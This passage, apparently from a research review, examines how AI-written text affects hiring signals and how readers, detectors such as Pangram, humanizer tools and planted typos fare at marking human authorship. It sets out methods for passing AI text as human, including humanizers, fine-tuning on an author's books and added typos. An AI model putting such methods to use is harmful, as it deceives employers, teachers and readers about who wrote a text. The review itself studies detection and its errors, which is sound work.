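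Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs filled or completed after the launch. This is consistent with the simulation, which predicts a fall of only 1.5% in the hiring rate. We also can't tell from the number of completed jobs whether employers passed over better workers.

### Better letters, no more interviews

Freelance coding is an unusual part of the labour market, and a cover letter for a graduate job has to do more. *Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on such letters. In the first, in spring 2024, 137 students at two Dutch universities each wrote a cover letter for an entry-level job at one of four large firms, including Philips and PwC. The researchers gave a random group ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and blocked it for the rest. Two recruiters from each firm graded the letters without knowing about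 the experiment.

ChatGPT improved the letters by 0.22 standard deviations on average, an estimate that barely meets the loosest usual threshold for statistical significance. The weakest letters improved most, but the students' chances of an interview didn't noticeably rise. Abbas Nejad and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear effect on interviews to which parts of the letters improved. ChatGPT helped with openings and closings, while recruiters decided mainly on the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the letter. Students asked for help with motivation in about seven in ten of their conversations with ChatGPT, but that part improved little. ChatGPT removed 39% of the language errors but also used longer words that made the letters harder to read, so their clarity stayed the same.

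The experiment had only 137 students, so it could have missed a modest effect on interviews. GPT-3.5 is also far behind the models of late 2026, which may write a much more convincing paragraph about wanting to work at Philips. If so, the part of the letter that held up against AI in 2024 would lose its value as a signal, as tailoring did on Freelancer.com.

### When AI helps the reader

Making good writing easier to produce doesn't always leave readers worse informed. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) had 343 people write job applications or start-up pitches, both in a field where they had experience and in one where they had none. Each person wrote first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience read the applications and pitches and estimated how likely each writer was to be experienced.

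ChatGPT made the pitches look better and more alike. Readers didn't think there were more experts, but they found it harder to pick out the real ones, and their errors rose by 4% to 9%. They were also willing to pay over $2 more per pitch for evidence such as a background check. Their accuracy fell only slightly, partly because it was already poor. Their average squared error was 0.30 without ChatGPT and 0.31 with it, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" every time.

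The average combines different results for two groups of writers. Readers' errors rose by roughly a sixth for writers from English-speaking countries and fell by about as much for writers from other countries, although a second measure of accuracy showed no clear difference for the latter group. Cowgill and colleagues attribute the split to differences in whom ChatGPT helps more. A native speaker who knows nothing about data science can question ChatGPT until her pitch sounds expert. Writers with weaker English seem to need some knowledge of the field to benefit much, so ChatGPT helped the experts in this group more than the novices and widened the gap between them.

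An earlier experiment by Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton found something similar with a simpler tool. In 2021 they gave job seekers on an online platform a writing assistant that mostly corrected spelling and grammar in short résumés. More of those job seekers got hired, and employers were no less satisfied with them. Abbas Nejad and colleagues, who describe the experiment, draw on its distinction between clarity and signalling. When an employer reads the text for its facts, removing errors can help her see skills that a worker really has, but it does harm when she reads the text as a test. With a letter like Ruth's, a reader can learn more from a human draft that AI has polished than from the rough draft, while a generated letter mostly shows what the model can do.

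### Why better tools can mean more work

In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests that employers who no longer trust letters could hold live conversations, give tests, or hire someone for the first 10% of a job. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models what happens when applicants have both a text that AI can help with and a "hard signal", such as a supervised work trial, that they must produce alone.

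Suppose, with invented figures, that passing for a strong applicant is worth $120 to anyone. Each step up in a letter's quality costs a weak applicant $40 of effort and a strong one $20. Three steps are enough to make imitation pointless, because they would cost the weak applicant the full $120, while the strong applicant spends $60. Now suppose a writing tool cuts the cost of a step to $15 for the weak applicant and $12 for the strong one. Three steps would cost the weak applicant only $45, so she would copy them. The strong applicant now needs eight steps to deter her, which costs $96. The strong applicant spends more even though each step costs less, because the tool has helped the weak applicant more. If standing out costs the strong applicant more than she gains from it, she gives up and both send the same letter.

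The average worker on Freelancer.com spent 1.5 minutes on an application before ChatGPT and 1.1 minutes in 2024, so the predicted extra work doesn't show up in time spent. Workers seem to have given up on the letter instead of using it to compete harder.

A work trial should help. Suppose the trial costs the weak applicant $60 of effort and the strong one $10. The letter then has to offset only the remaining $60 of the weak applicant's temptation, which takes four steps, and the strong applicant's total cost falls to $58. A long enough trial would make the better letter unnecessary.

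But Vaccari adds a company that sells the AI tool and chooses its design and price for profit. While letters still separate the two groups, its customers are the strong applicants, who buy help with the extra steps. A longer trial reduces the help they need, so the company can earn more by serving weak applicants instead. Its tool and price then let weak applicants match a modest letter that strong applicants write by hand. Employers end up with more verification but less information. This result assumes a single seller and has not been tested with data. When several companies sell the same existing tool, competition drives the price down to the cost of computing, and in the model the signals fully reveal ability again. Even then, strong applicants may have to spend more to prove their ability.

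### Skill and interest, but not authorship

Most of the measured collapse comes from a single website, Freelancer.com. Galdin and Silbert score tailoring differently from Cui and colleagues but find the same decline, so the two studies are good checks on each other's methods, but they cover the same market. Employers on Freelancer.com can also judge workers by their past reviews, whereas a school leaver applying to a university has no such record. The site also limits how many jobs a worker can apply for, while elsewhere AI could flood employers with applications.

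None of this evidence shows that employers wanted a human author. Someone who needs a web page repaired cares whether the worker understood the problem and will finish the job. For years a tailored proposal was a fair sign of both, so employers didn't need to ask who wrote it. If the site had displayed how many minutes each worker spent on the application, an employer might have been content with a proposal written by AI.

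The second experiment by Abbas Nejad and colleagues comes closest to testing authorship itself. They showed 401 recruiters a selection of the students' letters. Some recruiters learned which letters had involved ChatGPT, and others learned only that some had. Recruiters who had to guess did no better than chance. Knowing which letters had involved ChatGPT made no difference to ratings on average, but recruiters rated a strong letter more highly, and were more likely to want to meet its writer, when they knew that she had written it without AI. Proof of authorship therefore helped good writers and did almost nothing for weak ones. However, the recruiters got this information from the researchers. An applicant who adds "written without AI" to her own letter is making a claim that anyone could make, whether or not it was true.

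## Can readers or software recognise human style?

Recruiters couldn't tell by reading which cover letters had been written with help from ChatGPT. Yet many people think they can recognise AI text, and several companies sell software to detect it. The value of either judgement depends on its likelihood ratio and on how easily someone can make AI text pass as human.

### What ordinary readers listen for

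The best-known evidence uses text from models older than ChatGPT. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people to judge whether a person or an AI had written self-descriptions like those on job, dating and home-rental sites. Real users had written some, and language models of GPT-3's generation had written the rest. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50% to 52% of the time. Neither payment for correct answers nor immediate feedback helped much.

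The participants agreed with each other slightly more than chance would produce, though, so they must have shared some assumptions, which the researchers identified. Readers took long words and unusual word pairs as signs of a machine, but both were more common in the human-written profiles. They took family stories and the word "I" as signs of a person, but neither helped identify the source. Repetition and nonsense were useful clues. A separate group of 1,300 people marked which profiles were repetitive or nonsensical, without being asked who wrote them. A simple rule based on those marks identified the source 58.8% of the time, against 51.7% for readers who judged the source directly.

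Readers share assumptions about how humans write, and these can be used to deceive them. Jakesch and colleagues trained software to predict which profiles readers would take for human, then used it to select AI-written profiles. Readers judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, against 51.7% of the profiles people had written. A "human" verdict was therefore slight evidence that AI had written the profile, with a likelihood ratio of 51.7/65.7, or about 0.8. This worked without any improvement in the AI's writing, because the software only needed enough profiles to choose from.

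Readers in later studies have done only slightly better. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news fragments from 1,054 people, who rated human and machine text alike. This evidence is limited because about 98% of the fragments came from machines and none of the six models was newer than GPT-4o, from 2024. *TURING* (2026) has a more balanced design, with 500 texts in ten genres, half of them human. Its 214 readers were right about 59% of the time and found factual, structured formats easiest to judge. Teaching experience doesn't seem to help much. A review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), includes a test in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. These rates give a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 when a lecturer calls a text human.

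Longer texts from much newer models gave readers no clear advantage either. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had 15 avid readers compare two English translations of the opening 30 pages or so of recent novels, one by a professional translator and one by a system built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. After reading both, they correctly identified the AI version in 17 of 30 comparisons. When they compared the translations passage by passage, they preferred the human one in 522 of 772 cases, so they preferred the human translation more often than they identified it. Translation is an unusually hard test because the story and its details come from a human author in both versions.

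Feedback can improve this skill. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Participants who were told after each pair whether they were right became more accurate. This may be because they saw the two texts side by side, which the readers in Jakesch's experiment did not. Participants without feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident. Most teachers and editors also seldom find out whether their suspicions were correct.

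### Readers with practice

Some people do far better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine native English speakers and gave them batches of 60 articles. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*, and a model wrote the other half using the same titles and subtitles. For each article, the readers judged whether a human or AI had written it, rated their confidence and wrote an explanation.

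Four of the nine readers never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. They labelled 56.7% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also 51.7% of the human ones, with an average confidence of 4 out of 5. The other five regularly wrote or edited with AI. On the same batch, they identified 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabelled 4% of the human ones. These five then judged four more batches, which included articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro and some that the researchers had reworked to hide their origin. Their majority vote misjudged one of 300 articles.

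The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, citing words that models of the time overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". Non-users tended to suspect any fancy word. The experts also noticed sentence patterns, such as constant lists of three, and quotations in which every speaker sounded alike. One expert noticed that the models kept using the same few names for invented people. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones. The five experts relied on different clues, which is probably why they did better as a group than alone.

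Individually, the expert readers were much less dependable than when they voted together. One took contractions and slang as signs of human writing, and caught only 5 of the 30 articles by o1-pro and none of the 30 that the researchers had reworked to sound human. Another, who had never used Claude, mistook 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch for AI writing. The readers were also not a random sample. After one early recruit proved nearly perfect, Russell and colleagues hired four more people with similar backgrounds. The experiment therefore shows that such readers exist, but not how common they are, and it tested them only on polished journalism in American English. At $2 per reader, a five-person vote costs $10 an article, which is more practical for a literary prize than for a busy forum.

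The models in that study date from 2024. A later study, *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), reports that 19 annotators averaged 87.6% accuracy across 16 collections of text in nine languages. It set out to find how high human accuracy can go, so its annotators aren't typical readers. Some clues have also become less reliable. Russell's experts associated dashes with human writers, but by 2026 the long dash was a well-known sign of AI, and it misled some of Ferstler's readers.

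### Two communities, opposite signs

Outside the laboratory, people judge whether a text is AI-written without finding out whether they are right. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) studies the reasons they give for these judgements. Editors of the English Wikipedia can place a banner on any page they believe contains AI text. They did so 11,882 times between October 2024 and September 2026, and gave a reason for 6,046 of those banners. The paper compares these reasons with surveys of 74 high school and undergraduate students in Vermont, over 90% of whom said they could recognise AI writing at least sometimes.

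The students' most consistent sign of AI was neutral writing that showed no emotion, gave no opinion and took no side, whereas the Wikipedia editors' was a promotional or opinionated tone. The students also contradicted each other. Some recognised AI by its flowery words and others by its plain ones, and some by its mistakes and others by the lack of them.

Morgenstern and colleagues argue that people are reacting to a mismatch between a text and its setting, since readers expect opinions from a classmate but not from an encyclopedia. This fits the students' and editors' frequent use of "too" and "overly", as in "overly formal" or "too enthusiastic". The researchers didn't check whether any of the tagged text came from a machine, so both groups could be right about what they usually see. A chatbot may well sound evasive in a discussion of friendship and gushing in an article about a company.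 If so, each sign is useful evidence of AI writing in one setting and misleading in the other.

Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of the reasons editors gave for their tags that mentioned a feature of the wording fell from about 80% to under 20%. Most reasons came to cite an outside authority instead, increasingly a noticeboard where editors coordinate the clean-up of AI text. Three editors placed 70% of the tags, but the same shift appears, later and more weakly, when their tags are excluded. A tag based on the noticeboard adds little independent evidence to what is already on the noticeboard.

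People sometimes call a text AI-generated to criticise it, without meaning that AI wrote it. Morgenstern's survey included an exchange about ghosting (ending contact with someone without explanation), in which one person answers the other's balanced reply with "this feels very chatgpt". Some students read that as a rebuke of the reply, not a guess about who wrote it. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, found the same ambiguity in 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers. Some reviewers used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about shallow, formulaic books. In other cases, several reviewers of the same book independently gave concrete evidence, such as chatbot replies left in the text or an author who didn't seem to exist. Such evidence is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on judging style.

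Many readers can't explain why they think a person or an AI wrote a text. Velasquez and Teston (2026), in *It's Giving AI*, had 76 people judge research abstracts of uncertain authorship and explain their reasoning. One participant said, "It's hard to say exactly what tipped me off." Such a hunch may be correct, but a student accused because of one has nothing specific to respond to.

### What a detector measures

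Unlike watermarks, detectors work without cooperation from the company that made the model. The oldest type uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. The model assigns a probability to each word, given the words before it, and the detector averages the logarithms of those probabilities. In the simplest version, which *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes, a high average points to AI because models favour probable words. But people write predictable text too, for instance in legal notices and lab reports.

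A second type of detector learns from examples. Pangram's developers train it on human texts paired with closely matching AI ones, so that it can't use topic or length to tell them apart. They also train it on the kinds of human text it most often misclassifies, to reduce the number of people wrongly accused of using AI.

The third type is a general chatbot given a carefully worded question. This used to work badly. Desai and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged who wrote the prose with 55% accuracy, GPT-5.2 with 75% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 94%. The strongest chatbots now match trained detectors and give reasons for their verdicts. They also cost less, at $27 per thousand documents for GPT-6.1 Sol compared with $376 for Pangram.

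These methods infer who wrote a text from indirect evidence, and small differences in presentation can change their results. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) had AI models write Russian texts from differently worded instructions and scored the texts on four measures of machine-likeness. Changing the instructions lowered three of the scores and raised the fourth, although AI had written every text. In another test, removing only the emphasis marks changed a confident "machine" verdict to "human".

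Software can also identify individual writers. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, whose text had never been public, and it named the right reviewer for 55%. But an established writer can't use this to prove that she phrased a text herself, because the clues include what she says as well as how she says it, and passing a text through AI only partly hides its author. The method also doesn't help newcomers. Claude Opus 5.5 was given 91 stories by writers it didn't know and named none of those writers.

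### How often detectors are wrong

The best detectors now very rarely label human text as AI-written. Desai and colleagues tested detectors on 9,687 English documents reliably known to be human-written. Pangram flagged none of them, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. One of the paper's co-authors works for Pangram, but other researchers report similar results. The research group Epoch AI found no false positives for Pangram in 495 human passages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found none for Pangram or its rival GPTZero in 200 human texts, although a sample that size is still compatible with a false-positive rate of about 1.5%.

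These figures don't apply to every product or setting. Kirichenko cites a 2025 audit by Jabarian and Imas in which freely available detectors mistook up to 78% of human text for AI. When the auditors allowed at most one false accusation in 200, only one commercial detector could still catch AI text. Even good products disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 1,000 articles that Pangram had already labelled, and the two gave different verdicts on 118. Error rates also depend on which verdicts the user counts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. False positives were very rare for the label "AI", but GPTZero's rate rose tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts.

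Missing AI text is a more common error than flagging human text, and its frequency depends on which model wrote the text. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models rewrite abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018. Each model reduced an abstract to its key points and wrote a new one from them, so the prose was AI-generated but the ideas were still human. The detector Pangram flagged one of 5,000 original abstracts. But it classified as fully human 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model and the newest of the 23.

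Desai reports much better figures than Nakajima and Mizuno, with Pangram catching 97% of AI texts. However, AI generated those texts entirely, including the ideas, and Desai tested a newer version of Pangram. The two results are compatible, but schools and journals are more likely to receive text like Nakajima and Mizuno's, where a model has rewritten a person's draft.

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors to find out why performance varies so much. A detector trained on a model's own rewrites caught nearly all of them. A detector trained only on earlier models from the same company usually still caught most, but caught just 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites and 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Those two models' vocabulary had changed most from their predecessors'. Running all 23 specialised detectors together caught at least 98% of every model's rewrites, but also flagged 11.9% of the human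 abstracts. A single detector trained on all the models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

### What a flag means for the person accused

Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through a detector that catches 90% of AI essays, and AI wrote 200 of them. The outcome depends heavily on the false positive rate:

| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 10% |
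|---|---|---|
| AI essays flagged, out of 200 | 180 | 180 |
| Human essays flagged, out of 800 | 8 | 80 |
| Share of flagged essays that are human | 4% | 31% |

At a false-positive rate of 10%, nearly a third of the accused students are innocent. Even 1% can be too high when cheating is rare. If AI had written only 10 of the 1,000 essays, the detector would catch 9 of them and also flag about 10 innocent students, so a flag would be slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If errors fell at random at that 1% rate, a student who submitted 40 essays during a degree would also face a 33% chance of at least one false flag. At the 0.02% rate that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram, the university would wrongly accuse about one student for every six batches of 1,000 essays.

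However, these errors aren't random. Suppose 80 of the 800 honest students write in a second language, and all eight students who are falsely flagged are among them. The detector's overall false positive rate is still 1%, but the rate for second-language writers is 10%.

Nakajima and Mizuno cite evidence that detectors flag non-native English writers more often, and Kirichenko cites two further studies from 2026 in which scores differ between groups of writers. Morgenstern and colleagues describe a test in which 14 detectors correctly classified 96% of ordinary human texts but only 76% of human texts that software had translated into English.

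Pangram made no errors on Desai and colleagues' human documents, which gives some support to the rebuttal that a detector which flags almost nobody can't flag one group very often. But Desai and colleagues left all non-English texts and suspected machine translations out of that count, and they don't report error rates by the writer's first language. Their result therefore leaves open how often Pangram wrongly flags some of the writers at greatest risk.

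Being flagged for AI polishing may now be the bigger problem for people writing in a second language, who have more reason than native speakers to ask for such help. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), a model lightly edited human abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged none of the originals but 64% of the edited versions, and GPTZero flagged 38% of the edited versions. These flags are correct where the rules forbid all use of AI, but where polishing is allowed, they wrongly implicate people who followed the rules.

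Institutions already act on flags from AI-detection software. In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS screened its position papers with Pangram and rejected 178 (18.4%) without review. At a false positive rate of 0.02%, the expected number of wholly human-written papers among those rejected is well below one. That rate doesn't cover papers that people wrote and then polished with a model.

A false accusation can also start with readers. In May 2026 critics accused the eventual overall winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Granta*, which had published the story, investigated by asking Claude, and many people mocked it for this. The author was later cleared. Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta*'s method was only a few months ahead of its time. But a more accurate detector doesn't make it easier for an innocent writer to prove that the detector is wrong. Kirichenko points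 out that disputing someone's authorship is easier than proving one's own.

### Humanizers

Many people who use AI dishonestly don't submit its first draft. Humanizers rewrite AI text so that it reads as human or passes AI detectors. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, fewer than 4% of AI rewrites remained detectable after humanizing. Results vary much more among commercial humanizers. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examined 11 of them in October 2026. The average probability of human authorship given by seven commercial detectors was 0.13 for the least successful tool's output and 0.96 for the most successful tool's.

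Humanizers can introduce errors that an inattentive user won't notice. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived. Every tool changed or dropped at least one in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, but even when the researchers counted only numbers and names, 10 of the 11 tools altered one in at least a fifth of the documents. The tools that evaded detection best weren't reliably the worst at preserving these details. A forger has to check the result against the original or risk a reader finding a wrong date. These errors don't matter to someone sending thousands of messages that nobody will check.

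Catching humanized text tends to lead to more false accusations against honest writers. Wang and colleagues tried five detectors on rewritten versions of US government texts. The best, a general-purpose decision model called Jev, caught 57% of the rewrites when set to flag 5% of the human originals. At its simplest setting, which flags any text more likely than not to be AI, it wrongly flagged 24% of the originals.

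Further training can remove the familiar AI style without a separate humanizer. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), models imitated 50 award-winning authors. Detectors flagged 97% of the passages when the models worked from instructions and examples, but only 3% after further training on an author's own books. Readers also preferred the further-trained models' passages to those by expert human writers. The style that readers and detectors associate with AI seems to be largely that of chatbots in their usual form, rather than machine writing in general.

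### How much "looks human" is worth, and for how long

The value of a human-looking text as evidence of human authorship depends on who judges it and what kind of forgery the reader fears. The table gives the likelihood ratio of a "human" verdict, using results from Jakesch and colleagues, Russell and colleagues, Desai and colleagues, Nakajima and Mizuno, and *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*.

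| Judge and type of AI text | Human texts that pass | AI texts that pass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary readers, AI profiles | 51.7% | 51.6% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary readers, AI profiles selected to seem human | 51.7% | 65.7% | 0.8 |
| One heavy AI user, GPT-4o articles | 96% | 7.3% | 13 |
| Pangram, fully AI documents | 100% | 3% | 33 |
| Pangram, human abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 | 99.98% | 6.5% | 15 |
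| Pangram, human abstracts rewritten by Muse-Glimmer | 99.98% | 79.8% | 1.3 |
| Pangram or GPTZero, humanized rewrites | 100% | over 96% | under 1.05 |

When a good detector labels a text human, that is strong evidence that the text is not the unedited output of a model the detector can already recognise. It is almost no evidence that the writer didn't use a good humanizer or a sufficiently unfamiliar model. An ordinary reader's impression is no evidence in either case. The people most determined to deceive are also the most likely to take these extra steps, so a "human" label mainly rules out careless use of AI.

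An "AI" verdict can still be informative when a detector misses most AI text. Pangram flagged only 20.2% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, but it flagged just 0.02% of the human abstracts, so a flag was about a thousand times as common on the AI text. Style can therefore be good evidence that a machine helped, but the absence of a flag is poor evidence that none did.

Even an accurate detector can become much less reliable when a new model is released. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Pangram judged 66% of the model's abstracts to be fully human. A new version of Pangram in May was much better at catching them, but for about two months, anyone could pass most of the time by using the latest model. Nakajima and Mizuno found that detectors fail suddenly at certain model releases rather than decaying steadily with age, so past accuracy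 doesn't show whether a detector will catch text from the newest model. Writers adapt as well. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges rated AI-assisted writing as slightly more human when its writers expected detection software to check it than when they expected no check.

Future detectors can examine a text that is already published, so a forgery that passes now may be caught a few months later. This raises the expected penalty for anyone who writes under a real name. The threat isn't dependable, though, because newer detectors can miss text from older models. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors trained on three versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

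## Do typos and deliberate quirks still mark a human writer?

A writer can make text look human without a humanizer by misspelling a word. People hiding their use of AI now do this, and so do honest writers who fear a false accusation. This turns the typo from an accidental cue into a deliberate signal that anyone can fake with a single keystroke.

### What a mistake used to suggest

Readers have changed their minds about errors before. In England from the 1500s, printers introduced mistakes while setting type from handwritten manuscripts, and readers accepted this as unavoidable. Authors listed the mistakes on a slip inside the book, sometimes claiming the printer had been drunk. According to The Atlantic's *The Typo Vibe Shift*, the list made a book more credible because it showed that somebody had checked the text, and the typewriter later made typos look like the writer's own laziness.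 Nicole Ellison, who studies online communication at the University of Michigan, showed in 2006 that spelling mistakes in dating profiles put people off. Hindi (2026), in *Does a typo prove you’re human?*, quotes her explanation that readers thought the person was uneducated or didn't care.

Programmers have long seen mistakes as a way to make a machine pass for human. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell them apart. One objection was that the interrogator could set some sums and recognise the machine by its accuracy. Turing replied that the machine should get some of them wrong on purpose. In 1991 the first Loebner Prize, a contest based on his test, went to a program designed to make typing errors. An editorial in *The Economist* questioned the use of a computer that can't type.

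In experiments that Jakesch and colleagues published in 2023, readers were 5% more likely to call a profile AI-written if it had grammatical problems, although such profiles were 15% less likely to come from AI. Some readers attributed the errors to a bad machine and others to a fallible person. Among people who checked the profiles for flaws without judging who wrote them, 19.6% of ratings of human profiles and 14.8% of ratings of AI profiles noted grammar problems. An error is therefore only weak evidence of a human writer, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

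Those profiles came from models older than ChatGPT, which makes far fewer mistakes. *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023) ran a small set of texts through the grammar checker Grammarly, which found errors in the human texts and none in ChatGPT's. Clean text also became more common where people were probably using AI. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2025) found a significant rise in the share of peer reviews with no typos, though it acknowledges that ordinary correction tools could explain some of it. For a while, then, a typo was good evidence of a human writer. But the questionnaire study also put ChatGPT's texts through a humanizer, and the rewritten versions had about as many errors as the human ones.

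### How typos came to suggest a person

By 2026 many people had noticed that AI text had few errors. The Atlantic reports that some job applicants add typos to their cover letters to prove they wrote them themselves, and that some fans see an occasional misspelling in a celebrity's statement as a sign of sincerity. Ellison now thinks that "a typo maybe signals that you actually do care", because it suggests that the writer took the time to write the message herself.

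To Vima's *Writers Are Going to Extremes to Prove They Didn't Use AI*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report by Te-Ping Chen, describes several people who roughen their prose. Sarah Suzuki Harvard, a copywriter in Brooklyn who fears being accused of using AI, adds exclamation points and phrases like "hey yo, for real." Garrett Marcy, who works in finance in Florida, uses AI, then removes the long dashes, replaces some sentences with his own and leaves in accidental typos. Sean Chou, a technology entrepreneur in Chicago, has AI draft his LinkedIn posts and replaces each long dash with two short ones so that it looks typed by hand. A reader would see much the same roughness in the copywriter's prose as in that of the two AI users.

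Experiments only partly support the new view of typos. Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch (2024), in *Imperfectly Human*, had people chat with a simple scripted chatbot. One version typed "helo" and then corrected it with "*help", another left its typos uncorrected, and a third made none. 518 participants rated how human the chatbot seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. The version that corrected itself averaged 4.07, the one with uncorrected typos 3.50, and the one with no typos 3.45. The small difference between the last two could easily be chance. Bluvstein and colleagues suggest that correcting a typo shows a mind that monitors itself and cares what others think.

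Readers of a letter or an essay don't see the writer correct it, so the result on corrected typos is weak evidence about finished text. No experiment seems to have varied the typos in a letter or essay and then asked readers whether a person wrote it. The older studies of emails and essays that Bluvstein and colleagues review measured other judgements, and found that errors made writers seem less competent and less trustworthy. The agent in Bluvstein and colleagues' own main experiments was a program, which counts against treating typos as proof of a human writer. In another of their experiments, a corrected typo made an agent seem more human even to participants who knew it was a chatbot.

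### The arithmetic of a planted typo

Suppose that 40% of human emails and 2% of AI emails contain a typo (all figures here are invented). A typo is then 20 times as likely in a human email as in an AI one, so a reader who starts at even odds becomes 95% sure that a person wrote an email with a typo. If AI users add typos until 30% of their emails have one, a typo is only 1.33 times as likely in a human email, and the reader's confidence falls to 57%.

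| Stage (invented figures) | Human emails with a typo | AI emails with a typo | Likelihood ratio of a typo | Chance of a human author, email with a typo | Chance of a human author, clean email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only accidental typos | 40% | 2% | 20 | 95% | 38% |
| AI users add typos | 40% | 30% | 1.33 | 57% | 46% |
| Honest writers add them too | 70% | 30% | 2.33 | 70% | 30% |
| AI users catch up | 70% | 70% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

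In the third stage, honest writers can regain some credibility by making mistakes on purpose, but this makes careful writers less credible. Someone who still proofreads her emails now has a 30% chance of seeming human, down from 46%. In the last stage, most emails contain errors, so readers learn nothing from seeing one. Nobody gains by returning to clean prose while some readers still find it suspicious.

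The forgery in the second stage is already on sale as Sinceerly, a browser plugin that adds mistakes to emails. The investor Ben Horwitz built it with Anthropic's Claude and released it in April 2026. Tangermann, in *New Browser Plugin Adds Typos to Your AI-Generated Emails*, describes settings from "Subtle" to "CEO" that can add "sent from my iPhone", but also found that bugs had made the plugin largely useless soon after its launch. Three rewrites are free and unlimited ones cost $4.99 a month, according to Mashable's *New AI tool seeks to un-AI your writing* (2026). That is about a cent per email for someone who sends 500 a month, and a chatbot will do the same job if asked.

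Making the errors look natural isn't hard either. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that makes typos to test how well AI handles them. It substitutes neighbouring keys, drops or adds letters, and swaps adjacent letters only if a typist would use different hands for them. It puts more errors in longer words and towards the ends of words, as real typists do. On average, participants judged the errors natural in 10 of 15 English sentences, compared with 4.8 of 15 for a cruder program that ignored the keyboard. Some of the sentences had errors in 70% of their words, far more than a forger would need.

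People who plant errors by hand may be clumsier. Andy O'Bryan, who co-founded an online group for entrepreneurs interested in AI, told the *Journal* that he keeps finding a single mistake in the middle of an otherwise perfect paragraph. That pattern is slightly suspicious, but an honest writer who relies on a spell-checker can also miss an occasional "form" for "from".

### Avoiding what AI overuses

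Other writers avoid words associated with AI. Mezeklieva (2026) reports in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, that the frequency of the verb "delve" in large scholarly databases rose by more than 1,500% between 2022 and 2024. It fell once researchers and online communities had pointed out that ChatGPT often used the word. The frequency of less notorious ChatGPT words, such as "significant", kept rising.

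The em dash shows why avoiding AI's habits stops working as a way to look human. An article from McGill University cites an estimate that GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, used em dashes about 3.3 times as often as people do in standard essays. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study from the marketing agency Graphite, found that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra uses them 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT. A writer who removes her em dashes to look human is therefore making her writing more like Astra's.

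Many readers still treat a dash as a sign of AI. *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026) reports that in May 2026 social media users accused Nike of using AI because of a dash in a post about the tennis player Jannik Sinner. The post also said "This isn't just history", a construction that people associate with chatbots, and this was a better reason for suspicion. Druck found that Astra describes things by what they are not 12 times as often as human writers do.

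New models have many other habits. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports that Graphite found 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that the model uses at least twice as often as people writing on the same topics. Graphite hadn't asked the model to hide them. Software can check a text for thousands of patterns, but a writer trying not to sound like AI will avoid only the few dozen that people talk about, and those are the ones developers are most likely to have fixed.

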